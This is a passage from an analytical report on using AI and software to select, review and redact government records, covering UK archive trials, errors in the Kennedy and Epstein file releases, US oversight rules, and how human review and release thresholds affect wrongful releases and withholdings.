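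The suppliers received 118,677 files, each labelled with how long to keep it. The Kuppili Venkata team asked them to ignore each file's folder and use only its contents, to imitate a disorganised shared drive. The in-house classifier, a logistic regression, reached 93 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall for files worth keeping permanently. It missed about 430 of the 4,296 such files in the test.

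These results probably overstate the software's accuracy. Staff had labelled folders, and each file inherited its folder's label, so a trivial email in an important folder counted as worth keeping. Scores would also rise if files from the same folder were in both the training and test sets. Files for permanent preservation made up 23 per cent of the test set. If only 5 per cent were worth keeping, which is the top of the usual range for paper records, precision would be about 70 per cent at the same recall and false positive rate.

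Accuracy figures can be misleading in this task too. Naive Bayes, another simple classifier, was 84 per cent accurate, and 98 per cent of the files it selected were worth keeping, but it found only 30 per cent of the valuable files. A department that relied on it would have destroyed the other 70 per cent.

Only one of the three products with the best F1 scores had recall above 90 per cent. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues hesitate to call the others poor because they had no figures for human reviewers. They also reported the scores without product names because the suppliers had trained on different amounts of data. One product, whose F1 was below 0.7, used only 6 per cent of the files because somebody had to label each one through its interface, while the in-house tool used 96 per cent. A department with 100,000 unsorted files is more likely to label a small share of them, because labelling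 nearly all of them would leave few for the software to sort.

Rare categories were another weakness. One of the four labels for permanent preservation had hardly any examples, and the researchers warn that a classifier might discard every file of that kind with little change in its overall score. None of the products explained why it classified a file as it did, so an archivist would have had trouble spotting the pattern.

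The researchers also tried a decision tree, which sorts files through a series of simple tests, on descriptive data such as format and size. It marked 32 of 50,697 files from a real shared drive for permanent preservation, and staff agreed with all 32. This suggests good precision, but the researchers do not report checking the rest for valuable files it had missed.

The National Archives found that no product was best at every task, and concluded that AI could help with selection but not replace records managers' expertise. This fits its earlier research on legal search software, *The application of technology-assisted review to born-digital records transfer, Inquiries and beyond*, which found that people were still needed at every stage.

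### The Foreign Office's sensitivity review service

After a department selects its historical records, it must decide which ones the public may see. FCDO Services, which does this for the Foreign Office, began building a digital system in 2018 and launched the first version in April 2019. According to FCDO Services' *Using AI to process digital records*, the system uses reviewers' past decisions to find relevant information in new files, and the exemption rules described earlier to mark passages that may be sensitive.

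Reviewers with security clearance then decide what needs protection and recommend redactions. FCDO Services' *Digital records sensitivity review* lists the subjects they look for, including diplomacy, intelligence, military matters, the royal family, the economy and personal data. It describes the software as handling standard tasks so that reviewers can concentrate on whether a file is safe to transfer.

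According to the earlier account, a reviewer normally looks at and clears every document. The newer one is unclear on whether reviewers still read a document in full when the software has marked nothing in it. If they do not, they cannot catch anything the software missed.

FCDO Services claims that the system makes review quicker and reduces human error, but it appears to have published no figures for recall, precision, error rate or review time to support this. It also offers the service to other departments, which gives it a reason to present the system favourably. Glasgow's published classifier scores don't support the claims either, because they are for different software.

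By about 2020, FCDO Services had started working with the Treasury to see whether the system could handle Treasury records. This would have been a useful test of whether rules and decisions from diplomatic files also work on economic ones, where a sensitive passage might concern a bank or a tax plan. FCDO Services does not seem to have published the outcome.

Outside checks on a department's decisions are also uneven. A department that wants to keep a record closed must generally apply to the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives. It need not involve the council if its review finds that everything can be open, according to the National Archives' *Introduction to the Digital Appraisal, Selection and Sensitivity Review Maturity Assessment Tool*. The council might therefore notice if software closed too many records, but it would not see a file that the software and the reviewer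 had both wrongly judged harmless.

### What departments and practitioners report

The National Archives produced that assessment tool in 2025 to help departments judge how ready they are to select and review digital records. Staff rate their department on a five-point scale from "beginner" to "mastering" by answering questions about skills, funding, technology and senior support. The National Archives then recommends improvements.

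One question is whether the department knows how accurate its software is. The National Archives thinks this should be a requirement, especially when an outside company runs the system. The score measures how well a department manages the work, and a department could know its software's error rate precisely and still have bad software. A department can also score well without using AI if it has considered doing so and recorded its reasons for deciding against it. The scores therefore don't show how many AI projects have succeeded.

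The National Archives reports that most departments' records teams lacked digital skills, had little contact with the government's own digital specialists, and lacked the influence to get funding for this work. These problems make it harder for a department to test a supplier's claims. In the National Archives' trial, even the products that suppliers had designed for records managers came with data scientists on the project team.

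Jaillant, Kidd and Zhao published a broader study of practitioners, *Sifting the Digital Heap*, in March 2026. The researchers, from a project called GLOW, interviewed 27 people in Britain and the United States and held workshops with the Cabinet Office, according to an announcement circulated by CNI, a network of libraries and universities. Interviewees repeatedly said that there were now more digital records than people could process by hand. The study recommends using AI where it brings measurable benefits, particularly in selecting records, reviewing them for sensitivity and describing them. It also calls for common rules on transparency and human oversight, and for a national strategy that the National Archives could lead.

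The study adds that, because of generative AI, people increasingly want to ask an archive questions in ordinary language and receive summaries drawn from several collections. This could increase pressure for faster review, since an archive can safely give the public summaries only of records it has already cleared.

Interviews are a good way to learn how staff use a tool, what they distrust about it and what stops them from adopting it. They cannot show how often the tool is wrong, because its users rarely see the records it misses. Interviews with 27 people, whom researchers approached because of their involvement in the field, also cannot show how common a view is across government.

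The study is also not an independent check on the Cabinet Office's software. The department was a partner in the project, and the project's lead researcher, Lise Jaillant, had written *AI to review government records* (2025) with Canning, who leads the team behind the software. These ties gave the researchers access to people who know the work well, but somebody else would need to test the software's error rate.

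John Sheridan of the National Archives told the researchers that a good system would work like a series of sieves. Simple tools would remove the obvious material, and more advanced ones would pass the most promising records to experts. This would save experts' time, but each stage can lose valuable records. If three stages each keep 95 per cent of the valuable records they receive, only 86 per cent will reach the experts. An agency that tested only the last, most advanced tool would miss about two-thirds of those losses.

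## Errors found in released and withheld records

Trials like these count mistakes before they reach the public. Two large American releases contained errors that did reach the public. These were the Kennedy assassination files of March 2025 and the Justice Department's files on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, most of which came out in January 2026. Officials say they used AI on the Kennedy records, and the Epstein reviewers worked on a platform that offers it. No public evidence shows that AI caused the errors in either release, although too little is known about the Epstein review to rule it out.

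### The Kennedy files

On Monday 17 March 2025 President Trump announced that the government would release its remaining Kennedy files the next day, without redactions. According to the New York Times report *In rush to release Kennedy files, personal information went public, too* (2025), officials spent hours poring over the documents to assess the risks. The 64,000 pages released contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of them still alive, and the complete personnel file of at least one CIA agent. A former government contractor learned from a reporter that his number was in a file from 1977. According to The Journal's *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (2025), another document exposed more than two dozen people who had sought security clearances in the 1990s to review Kennedy records.

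The government had already found much of this information. Davisson (2025), testifying to Congress for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, points out in *Statement of John Davisson* that many of the records had been released before with the personal details blacked out, and that officials removed those redactions for the new release. According to a person with knowledge of the effort quoted in the Times report, administration officials knew some personal information would come out. Software that recognised every Social Security number would therefore have made no difference unless somebody had been willing to act on its warnings.

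Three months later, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, credited AI tools with speeding up the release of files on the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, in remarks her office published as *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (ODNI, 2025). Previously, she said, people had to "look at every single one of these pages". Idaho Business Review's *AI speeding up intel work, including release of JFK files* (2025) reports her as saying that the tools scanned for material that should remain classified. The transcript is vaguer about what the tools looked for. It mentions classification and declassification, but her only example is information that might be sensitive for living relatives.

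Latin Times' *Tulsi Gabbard Fed Potentially Classified Documents Into AI* (2025) noted that Gabbard did not explain how the tools made decisions or what safeguards applied. She also did not say whether anyone had used them on the March batch. The tools may have flagged the Social Security numbers and been overruled, or they may never have been used on those pages. Her claim about speed is also weak evidence that the tools work, at least for the John F. Kennedy files, because reviewers have little to decide when they are ordered to release everything.

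### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which Trump signed on 19 November 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The department could redact information that identified victims, but not information that was merely embarrassing or politically sensitive. It missed the deadline but had released nearly 3.5 million pages by 30 January 2026.

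Newsday (2026) found nude photographs, victims' names and faces, and bank account and Social Security numbers in the January release. Within days, the Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents and media files. Lawyers had told the court that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. The department blamed "technical or human error", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files* (2026). Survivors have since described harassment and physical threats.

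The department put the share of released pages found to expose victims at 0.1 per cent. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, calculate that this is more than 3,000 pages. The figure covers only errors found by early February, and it is a share of all released pages, most of which may never have mentioned a victim. The department has not published how many pages contained victims' details, which is needed to work out how often reviewers protected them. If reviewers missed 3,500 pages, for example, they protected 96.5 per cent of the pages that needed it if there were 100,000 such pages, but only 65 per cent if there were 10,000.

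People did most of the review. The Justice Department's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress, describes more than 500 first-level reviewers, followed by 40 specialised lawyers who checked samples of their work. New York prosecutors also checked records covered by court orders, reading every document in which a search had found a known victim's name, especially sensitive categories, and a random sample of the rest.

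These checks relied heavily on a list of names. According to the Justice Department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), the software highlighted listed names but could miss misspellings, and the highlighting did not work on images or Excel files, so reviewers had to search those themselves. The list was also incomplete. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a week after the release, the department told judges that victims and their lawyers had supplied new names, nicknames, email addresses and family names, and that staff were running further searches for them.

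It is not known whether the reviewers also used AI, and highlighting names from a list does not require machine learning. In November 2026, Katie Phang, a lawyer and broadcaster who is suing the department over withheld records, drew attention to a sworn declaration that named Everlaw as the review platform. Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) says it was unclear whether reviewers used them. A sentence in the Engadget article on redaction tools can be read as attributing the Epstein redactions to AI, but its "it" more likely refers to redaction itself.

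Other explanations have better support. A report by the Republican-led House Oversight Committee said the names were missed "presumably" because of speed, as quoted in the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). The department had collected over six million pages. If 500 people had shared them equally and worked every day from the signing of the law to the January release, each would have read about 170 pages a day, or one every three minutes over eight hours. Most reviewers probably had less time per page, since all 500 are unlikely to have worked for the whole period.

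The committee also described excessive redaction. The department had hidden the name of the man to whom Epstein sent an email about a "torture video", and members of Congress who read the original identified him as an Emirati businessman. Fowler and Diaz found men's faces blacked out and women's left visible, the reverse of the department's stated policy. Phang pointed to a redacted email address that belonged to Epstein, although the protocol exempted his addresses from redaction. The declaration included instructions for batch redaction, so a batch command that covered every email address could have caused this error, or a reviewer could have forgotten the exception.

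Some of the excess redactions had a more innocent cause. The department told Congress that reviewers had at first redacted certain people's names as possible victims, then decided they weren't victims. Reviewers left those names visible after that, but earlier redactions could remain.

Court proceedings may establish more about the errors. On 24 November 2026 a federal magistrate judge let five survivors pursue a privacy claim against the government, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed*. The government admitted "some mistakes" but denied acting wilfully, and the judge has not found that it broke the law. The survivors also allege that two AI products, Google's AI Mode and xAI's Grok, kept circulating their details after the department had removed many of them. If so, AI caused harm after the release, whatever caused the original errors. In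 Phang's case, another judge ordered the department to file its administrative record by 1 December, which could show what instructions the reviewers received. The department's inspector general is also auditing the redactions.

### How the errors arise

The two releases, along with the audits and tests described earlier, illustrate most of the ways review fails. The table separates errors by people or ordinary software from those documented for AI.

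| Error | Documented example | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed identifier | A survivor's name left visible on the last page of a transcript | Documented for whole cables: reviewers found exempt ones among those the State Department's model had marked for release. Expected for names. |
| Text recoverable under a redaction | A court filing in the Epstein files whose hidden text readers could copy | Expected only |
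| Misread scan | Two newspaper columns merged into one sentence in the Clinton White House files | Documented in test data. Expected in releases. |
| Another agency's information missed | Records that agencies took back from the US National Archives because another agency had not reviewed them | Documented as a weakness of the State Department's model. No known release traced to it. |
| Harmless details that identify someone in combination | Family names and nicknames that the Justice Department had to add to its searches | Expected only |
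| Same passage treated differently in two copies | Six versions of one presentation in the Epstein files, each with different redactions | Expected only, though a model in one test often reversed its own first answer |

The transcript in the first row comes from *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW. Reviewers had removed the survivor's name throughout her testimony but missed it on the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. The name was still online six months after the release. A search should have found it if it was spelled correctly and the page was searchable. DW does not report either detail, so the miss could be a human error or a failed search.

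Some released records contain recoverable text because the redactions were applied badly, not because anyone failed to recognise a secret. A PDF can store the letters on a page separately from the shapes drawn over them. If someone draws a black box over a name but leaves the letters in the file, a reader can select the box, copy it and paste the name into another document. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* describes the newspaper recovering text this way. One affected document was a 2021 civil suit against Epstein's executors. In the Substack article *Redacted Material in Some Epstein Files Is Easily Recovered*, justiceforkennedy says it was unclear how the redactions had been made. The department may not have been at fault, because it published third parties' documents with whatever redactions they already had.

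An AI tool that chose every redaction correctly could still expose the redacted text if it only drew boxes over it. This fault is easy to test for before release, because a program can extract all the text from the finished file and search it for the words reviewers meant to remove.

Misread scans are harder to catch because the software may not flag them. Suppose character recognition reads each letter correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. An exact search for a 14-letter name would then miss about 13 per cent of its occurrences, because at least one letter would be wrong. Software that tolerates small differences in spelling would find more of them, but it would also return more false matches. Neither kind of search helps with a photograph or a handwritten note whose text the software has not extracted.

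The Epstein files do not seem to include a case of another agency's secret being released by mistake. The protocol required reviewers to report anything that appeared classified, and the department says it withheld nothing on national security grounds. The 2006 audit and the State Department's cable programme are still the best evidence of this kind of error.

The protocol required reviewers to remove details that seem harmless alone but could together identify a victim, including the names of her relatives and associates and where and when she went to school or worked. For example, a school and graduation year might fit 400 people, and a former employer mentioned in another document might fit only two of them. During Maxwell's trial, some victims' associates testified under false first names such as "Matt" and "Brian". These names were too common to put on the list, so reviewers had to judge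 from context whether "Matt" meant the witness. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI fails at this kind of judgment.

### Copies that do not match

Duplicate records make exposure more likely, because a reader needs only one copy with a missed redaction. If reviewers miss a name in 5 per cent of copies, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of six copies exposes it is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 per cent. Among the audio files, DW found a copy of a call to a tip line with the caller's telephone number bleeped out, but another copy in the same dataset included the caller's full name and contact details.

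The Justice Department had told reviewers to tag duplicates and move on, but reviewers still examined many copies separately. The department warned Congress that inconsistencies were likely, partly because the guidance had changed. A reviewer who opened a document before a victim's name was added to the list could leave the name visible, while a colleague who opened another copy a week later would remove it.

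Software can help with this problem by matching copies and applying the same redactions to all of them, or by rerunning an updated list over every page. Identical files are the easiest to match. DW compared files by their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anything in the file changes. Hashes can identify exact copies and reveal later edits, but they cannot connect two versions of a presentation that differ by a single black box. For that, software has to compare the text, sound or images themselves. Copying redactions also spreads mistakes, since a name missed in the first version would stay visible in all six versions.

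Using hashes, DW found that more than 500,000 files had disappeared from the department's site within about two weeks. This figure is not a count of errors, because DW does not establish why the department removed each file, and the collection contained many duplicates. Withdrawing files achieves little once others have copied them. DW could make the comparison only because a public project had already saved the earlier files.

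### Learning from past over-withholding

Critics of AI in records review worry at least as much about records it will wrongly withhold as about those it will wrongly release. They argue that agencies already redact too much and that a system trained on agency decisions will do the same. Abigail Kunkler, a law fellow at EPIC, told FedScoop that automating redactions "almost guarantees" that the Department of Homeland Security will over-redact. A FOIA expert at the University of Florida, quoted by Engadget, expects AI to become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

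A classifier learns past reviewers' mistakes, but it does not necessarily make them at the same rate. Suppose reviewers withheld 30 per cent of harmless passages of one kind, such as routine notes of who attended a meeting, with no pattern the software can detect. A well-calibrated classifier will give every such passage a score of 0.3. The agency will then withhold all of them if its threshold for withholding is below 0.3, and none if it is higher.

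| Share of such passages that reviewers withheld | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Software releases all | Software releases all |
| 30% | Software releases all | Software withholds all |
| 60% | Software withholds all | Software withholds all |

Automation can therefore remove an inconsistent habit of over-withholding or turn it into a fixed rule. Kunkler's "almost guarantees" is too strong as a general claim. It also assumes that the department's tool learns from past responses, which the tool's public description does not establish. A language model that works from written instructions does not have to learn from an agency's old decisions, although it may still flag too much for other reasons.

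An agency could relabel its training records by having a panel review a sample of old refusals under current guidance, then train the software on the panel's decisions. This would also deal with records that reviewers rightly withheld years ago but that have since become harmless. The agency would need a panel because there are too few appeal rulings to replace ordinary decisions, but it would be hard to find members who do not share the original reviewers' habits.

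Another reply accepts some over-withholding as the price of safety, because a wrongful release is so hard to undo. If a wrongful release does *R* units of harm and a wrongful withholding does *W*, and *p* is the probability that a passage is sensitive, withholding does less expected harm when

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*)

An agency that considers a wrongful release nine times as bad as a needless redaction should therefore withhold any passage with a probability above 0.1. This is reasonable if *p* is the probability that the passage is sensitive. But a classifier trained on past decisions estimates the probability that a reviewer would have withheld it. Those reviewers also knew that a leak was worse than a needless redaction, and many probably withheld doubtful passages for that reason. Applying a low threshold to a classifier trained on their decisions counts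 the same caution twice. In the table, the low threshold means that passages reviewers withheld 30 per cent of the time are always withheld. A low threshold is much easier to justify when used with relabelled records than in place of them.

Agencies can also promise that a person will review every refusal. The State Department did this with the 1998 cables, but when reviewers objected to many of the retrained model's refusals, the department concluded that the reviewers had misread the guidance. The department may have been right, but the episode shows that human review corrects inherited over-withholding only if reviewers' objections can prevail. Reviewers also need enough time to find errors. More than 600 government information specialists have left federal service since January 2025, and Kunkler argues that the remaining staff, under pressure to be efficient, cannot check AI's work carefully.

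Relabelling a fresh sample each year would also help to keep hurried approvals from becoming the next year's training labels.

### Why wrongful withholding is harder to detect

Wrongful releases are easier to discover than wrongful withholdings because anyone can search public files. In the Epstein case, survivors, their lawyers, reporters and strangers on the internet all did so, and the people whose names appeared had good reason to complain. Only someone who can see the redacted text can discover a wrongful withholding, and most people who can see it are officials of the agency that redacted it.

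The excessive redactions in the Epstein files became known mainly through people with unusual access. Members of Congress could read the original email, which is how the recipient's name emerged. Judge Emmet Sullivan personally examined FBI agents' handwritten notes of interviews with an alleged victim before ordering their publication, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Gives DOJ 14 Days to Release FBI Notes*. The department had argued that handwriting was difficult to redact, but Phang replied that it had already released more than 100 handwritten records with redactions. A member of the public who files an ordinary request will seldom have a judge or a member of Congress check the original.

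Records withheld whole are harder to notice than redactions. The Justice Department did not publish files that its platform could not open. It also left out documents in foreign languages, because first-level reviewers could not tell whether they were relevant. It disclosed both omissions, and Sullivan has ordered a progress report on the foreign-language records. The protocol also required reviewers to tag victims' school and immunisation records as "non-responsive", meaning outside the law's scope. Withholding these records may well be right, but the tag hides that officials made a privacy decision.

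When one copy of a document shows a sentence that another copy hides, readers can judge whether the redaction was justified. They cannot do this for passages that reviewers redacted from every copy, so more consistent redaction protects victims but also makes over-redaction harder to expose.

Wrongful releases can go unnoticed too. Energy Department searchers found nuclear weapons information in public files that other agencies had opened without recognising it, and a foreign intelligence service that found such a page would not report it. Even so, complaints overrepresent wrongful releases. Suppose software makes 100 errors of each kind, and the agency hears about 60 of the wrongful releases and five of the wrongful withholdings. Wrongful releases will appear to its managers to be 12 times as common, and they will lower the threshold for withholding. The additional refusals will produce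 few complaints, so the managers' decision will seem right.

To correct for this, an agency would need a blind check of a random sample of the records it withheld, including those tagged as irrelevant or unreadable. The DOJ inspector general's plan for the Epstein audit, *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance*, covers both redaction and withholding but does not specify a random sample of withheld records.

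## How human review is organised and required

American rules mainly cover who is responsible for a decision and how the agency must defend it. They leave the agency to decide how many records people read, and they do not generally require a blind check of the records it withheld.

### Who may declassify

Under the 2009 executive order, officials can declassify information if they classified it and still hold the same post, succeeded the person who classified it, or supervise either of them. An agency can also delegate the authority to other officials in writing. On a plain reading, software cannot be a declassification authority because it cannot hold an office. But the order does not require the responsible official to read each record. An official could approve a list of 70,000 cables after checking only a sample, much as the Cabinet Office's record officer approves a list of deletions,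 and would still be the person who declassified them.

Under the order, information that still meets the standard for classification can be declassified in exceptional cases if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Only the agency head or the senior official in charge of classification can decide this, and somebody has to refer the question to them first. A model trained on routine decisions has few if any examples of these decisions to learn from. If it marks a cable as exempt and nobody reads the cable, nobody will refer the question to a senior official.

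These limits bind officials, but the president can override them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported the president's remark about Pulte, one of his appointees. A former official replied that Pulte could declassify a lot if he didn't care about exposing cyber exploits, harming foreign relationships or getting people killed. As with the Kennedy files, careful review cannot protect a secret if someone with enough authority decides to release it.

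### What an agency must justify under FOIA

According to *AI Meets FOIA Law* (Coyle, 2026), a requester who sues under FOIA can make the agency show that it designed its search to find all the relevant documents and that it released whatever it could reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The agency usually justifies its redactions with a Vaughn index, which lists the exemption claimed for each withheld passage or record.

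Coyle wants AI tools to produce this index, keep a log of the search terms and record systems they used, and redact a copy so the original stays intact. Courts already expect agencies to produce some of these items, while others are Coyle's own proposals. The one-page table, which Coyle made with an AI tool, does not show which items are which.

Software that gives a reason for every redaction could quickly draft an index for heavily redacted files, but checking the index could take a long time. In one HHS test, software applied 148,813 redactions. If an official spent 30 seconds confirming the reason for each, the work would take 1,240 hours, unless the court accepted explanations by category. Officials defend redactions in court through sworn declarations, so they need grounds for believing what they swear. They can use a sampled error rate to estimate how often the software is wrong, but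 not to determine whether a particular passage is exempt. Courts do not appear to have decided whether they would accept a declaration based on such a rate.

The most direct official advice comes from OGIS, the National Archives office that acts as FOIA ombudsman. In a September 2025 assessment, it advised agencies that AI can help but is "not a substitute" for a FOIA professional's judgement about exemptions and foreseeable harm. OGIS also urged agencies to explore AI to respond faster. It did not specify whether a professional must examine every redaction or may approve them in bulk. A federal advisory committee had recommended that agencies ask the software industry for information about AI tools, and officials were still drafting that request when OGIS published its advice.

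Agencies also have fewer professionals to exercise this judgement. Full-time FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16 per cent between fiscal 2024 and 2025 while backlogs grew by 27 per cent, according to OGIS's *Appendix B (The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report)* (2026). The backlog per employee therefore rose by about half. Americans for Prosperity Foundation argues in *AI and FOIA* that agencies need to put more human effort into preparing their data for AI, and that the government has dismissed the technologists who could have helped FOIA officers most.

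### What ISOO's notice covers

On 30 March 2026 ISOO (2026) issued a notice on using AI with classified information and with controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government must still protect. Staff may not enter either kind into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment that lacks the necessary approval. This affects FOIA offices as well as declassification programmes, because FOIA files often contain personal details that count as controlled information. ISOO also advises agencies to consult their technology, security and classification staff before allowing such information on a system.

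The notice contains no rules on accuracy, testing or human review. An agency could comply with it and still use a model that misses half the informants' names, provided the model runs on an approved network. ISOO acknowledges that agencies are adopting AI faster than the government can write guidance, so more guidance may follow.

ISOO wrote the notice's definitions to help agencies protect information, but some are also relevant to accuracy. A "closed" system stays the same until its developers change it, and usually gives the same output for the same input. Staff can test it once and know which version they tested, but it will not adapt when a new subject becomes sensitive. An "open" system may keep learning from its users, so an agency cannot assume that earlier test results still apply.

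### The high-impact category

The main federal rules on testing AI are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the software's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on certain interests. These include a person's privacy and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified. For high-impact AI, an agency must:

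- test the tool before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in practice;
- assess its benefits, costs, data and likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment;
- monitor its performance, with periodic human review where feasible;
- train and assess the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
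- offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements. They must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would seriously impede critical work. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and staff apply the safeguards where feasible. OMB sets no minimum accuracy, so each agency decides what counts as adequate performance.

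The memorandum probably does not cover most declassification software because it excludes AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that generally includes networks built to handle classified information. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact safeguards, though OMB encourages them to comply. The rules therefore apply mainly to FOIA tools on unclassified networks, even though the definition of high-impact AI mentions classified information.

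### Why Homeland Security's redaction tool fell outside it

DHS listed its planned redaction tool as not high-impact. It does apply the high-impact label to 23 per cent of the uses in its AI inventory, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The share is 36 per cent at the Justice Department and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs, but HHS gave the label to only two of its nearly 450 entries.

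FedScoop reports no explanation from DHS, but HHS's reasoning about other tools suggests a likely one. HHS decided that two child-welfare tools were not high-impact because they only extracted information from forms and were not a principal basis for any decision. DHS could similarly argue that its software only recommends redactions and that employees make the decisions. Redaction is also not among the 15 kinds of use that OMB requires agencies to presume are high-impact, and requesters can already appeal. DHS could add that, given its backlog, extra paperwork would delay a tool the public needs.

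Redaction tools could still count as high-impact under OMB's wording. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and the list of 15 such uses is not exhaustive. A missed redaction can affect someone's privacy by exposing their address. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that redaction is a legal question on which people disagree, and that he doubts agencies will test FOIA tools properly.

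Whether the tool fits the definition should depend on how much employees read. The software may be only an aid if they read every page in full, but if they look only at the proposed redactions, a passage it misses stays visible mainly because the software did not flag it, and the tool seems to fit the definition. DHS had not yet deployed the tool when it chose the label, so the agency could still change the label. A different label would require testing, but the public might still not see an error rate, because OMB requires agencies to publish their determinations and waivers, not their test results.

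### Four ways to divide the reading

How much safety human review adds depends on which records people read. The table uses the same invented collection of 100,000 records, where software wrongly releases 500 and wrongly withholds 9,500. It generously assumes that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the mistakes in the records they read and never reverse a correct decision. It also assumes that the 20,000 records nearest the software's threshold contain 60 per cent of each kind of mistake.

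| What people read | Records read | Wrongful releases left | Wrongful withholdings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| The 20,000 most uncertain records | 20,000 | 260 | 4,940 |
| Every refusal | 14,000 | 500 | 1,900 |
| A random 10 per cent of releases | 8,600 | 460 | 9,500 |

Having people read every record can catch both kinds of mistake, although automation bias would reduce the benefit if reviewers saw the software's suggestions first. It can also take more staff time than is practical. Baron and Wilczek (2026) report in *FOIA's Future* that the National Archives has opened less than 1 per cent of the 634 million White House emails it holds, mainly because archivists check them by hand for personal details and other exempt information. At one minute per email, checking them all would take about 5,900 people a full year. Under current policy, emails from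 George W. Bush's presidency that contain personal details will not be fully open until 2084. An agency that requires people to check every record may therefore keep millions of harmless records closed for decades.

In the table, reviewers who read only the uncertain records read about 83 for each wrongful release they prevent, compared with 215 if they read all 86,000 releases. This advantage depends on the software giving uncertain scores to the records it gets wrong. If the uncertain group contained only 20 per cent of the mistakes, 420 wrongful releases would remain. This is a realistic danger, because the classifiers tested on leaked cables made many of their mistakes with high confidence.

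Reading every refusal is a good way to reduce over-withholding, but it cannot prevent wrongful releases by the software and can even add to them. If reviewers mistakenly released 5 per cent of the 4,500 records that the software had rightly withheld, wrongful releases would rise from 500 to 725.

Checking a random sample of releases catches few mistakes. A 10 per cent sample will contain about 50 of the 500 missed sensitive records, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those will find 40. The other 460 will be released, including ten that a reviewer read and passed. An agency that describes its releases as "subject to human quality control" may only be checking a sample in this way.

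The sample is more useful for estimating how many sensitive records the whole batch contains. Forty sensitive records in a sample of 8,600 suggest about 400 in the full batch of 86,000. If the agency knows that its reviewers catch only 80 per cent of sensitive records, it can correct the estimate to 500, though sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 370 to 680. The agency can then decide whether to release the batch, but only if it has held the records back until reviewers finish the sample.

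An agency can also combine these designs, as the State Department did with the 1998 cables.

### Setting the release threshold

The agency also has to choose the score below which software may release a record. It can derive this threshold from the earlier comparison of expected harms. If *Cw* is the harm from a wrongful withholding and *Cr* the harm from a wrongful release, release is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the record is sensitive, is below *Cw* / (*Cw* + *Cr*).

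If a wrongful release is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful withholding, the threshold is 1 per cent. If exposing an informant is 9,999 times as harmful, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.01 per cent. An agency should therefore set separate thresholds for different exemptions, or have people read every record that might name a source.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about one in 100 records with a score of 0.01 is sensitive. Many classifiers rank records well but give scores that are too high or too low as probabilities. If 3 per cent of the records with a score of 0.01 are sensitive, releasing one has an expected loss of 2.97, about three times that of withholding it.

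The State Department's 1997 test provides a partial check on whether the model's scores were calibrated. The model marked a cable exempt only if it scored above 0.90, so if the scores were calibrated, reviewers should have exempted more than 90 per cent of those cables. They had exempted 81 per cent, so either the model was overconfident about these cables or the reviewers had been too ready to declassify them. Among cables that scored below 0.01, reviewers had exempted 0.71 per cent. That is consistent with calibration, but this average does not show the risk for cables just under the 0.01 threshold.

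To check calibration, staff can group records by score and have reviewers judge a sample from each group. They can then replace each score with the share of its group's sample that was sensitive. Checking low scores takes a lot of reading because even a large sample may contain few sensitive records. In a sample of 1,000 records from a group with a true rate of 1 per cent, staff would expect to find ten sensitive ones, and finding ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

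Calibration can also fail when the share of sensitive records changes. Suppose the agency calibrated its software on a year in which 1 per cent of records were sensitive, then used it on a year in which 5 per cent were. Even if the sensitive records looked the same, a record scored at 0.5 per cent would now have about a 2.6 per cent chance of being sensitive. Under a 1 per cent threshold, the software would release such records, although they should stay closed.

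The formula so far allows only release or refusal. If a person can read the record at a cost of *k* and always decides correctly, the agency should release it unread only when the expected cost of wrongful release, *p* × *Cr*, is below *k*, and refuse it unread only when the expected cost of wrongful refusal, (1 − *p*) × *Cw*, is below *k*. If wrongful refusal costs 1, wrongful release costs 99 and a reading costs 0.1, software should release records below about 0.1 per cent, refuse those above 90 per cent and send the rest to people. Having a reviewer available therefore lowers the release threshold to a tenth of its former level.

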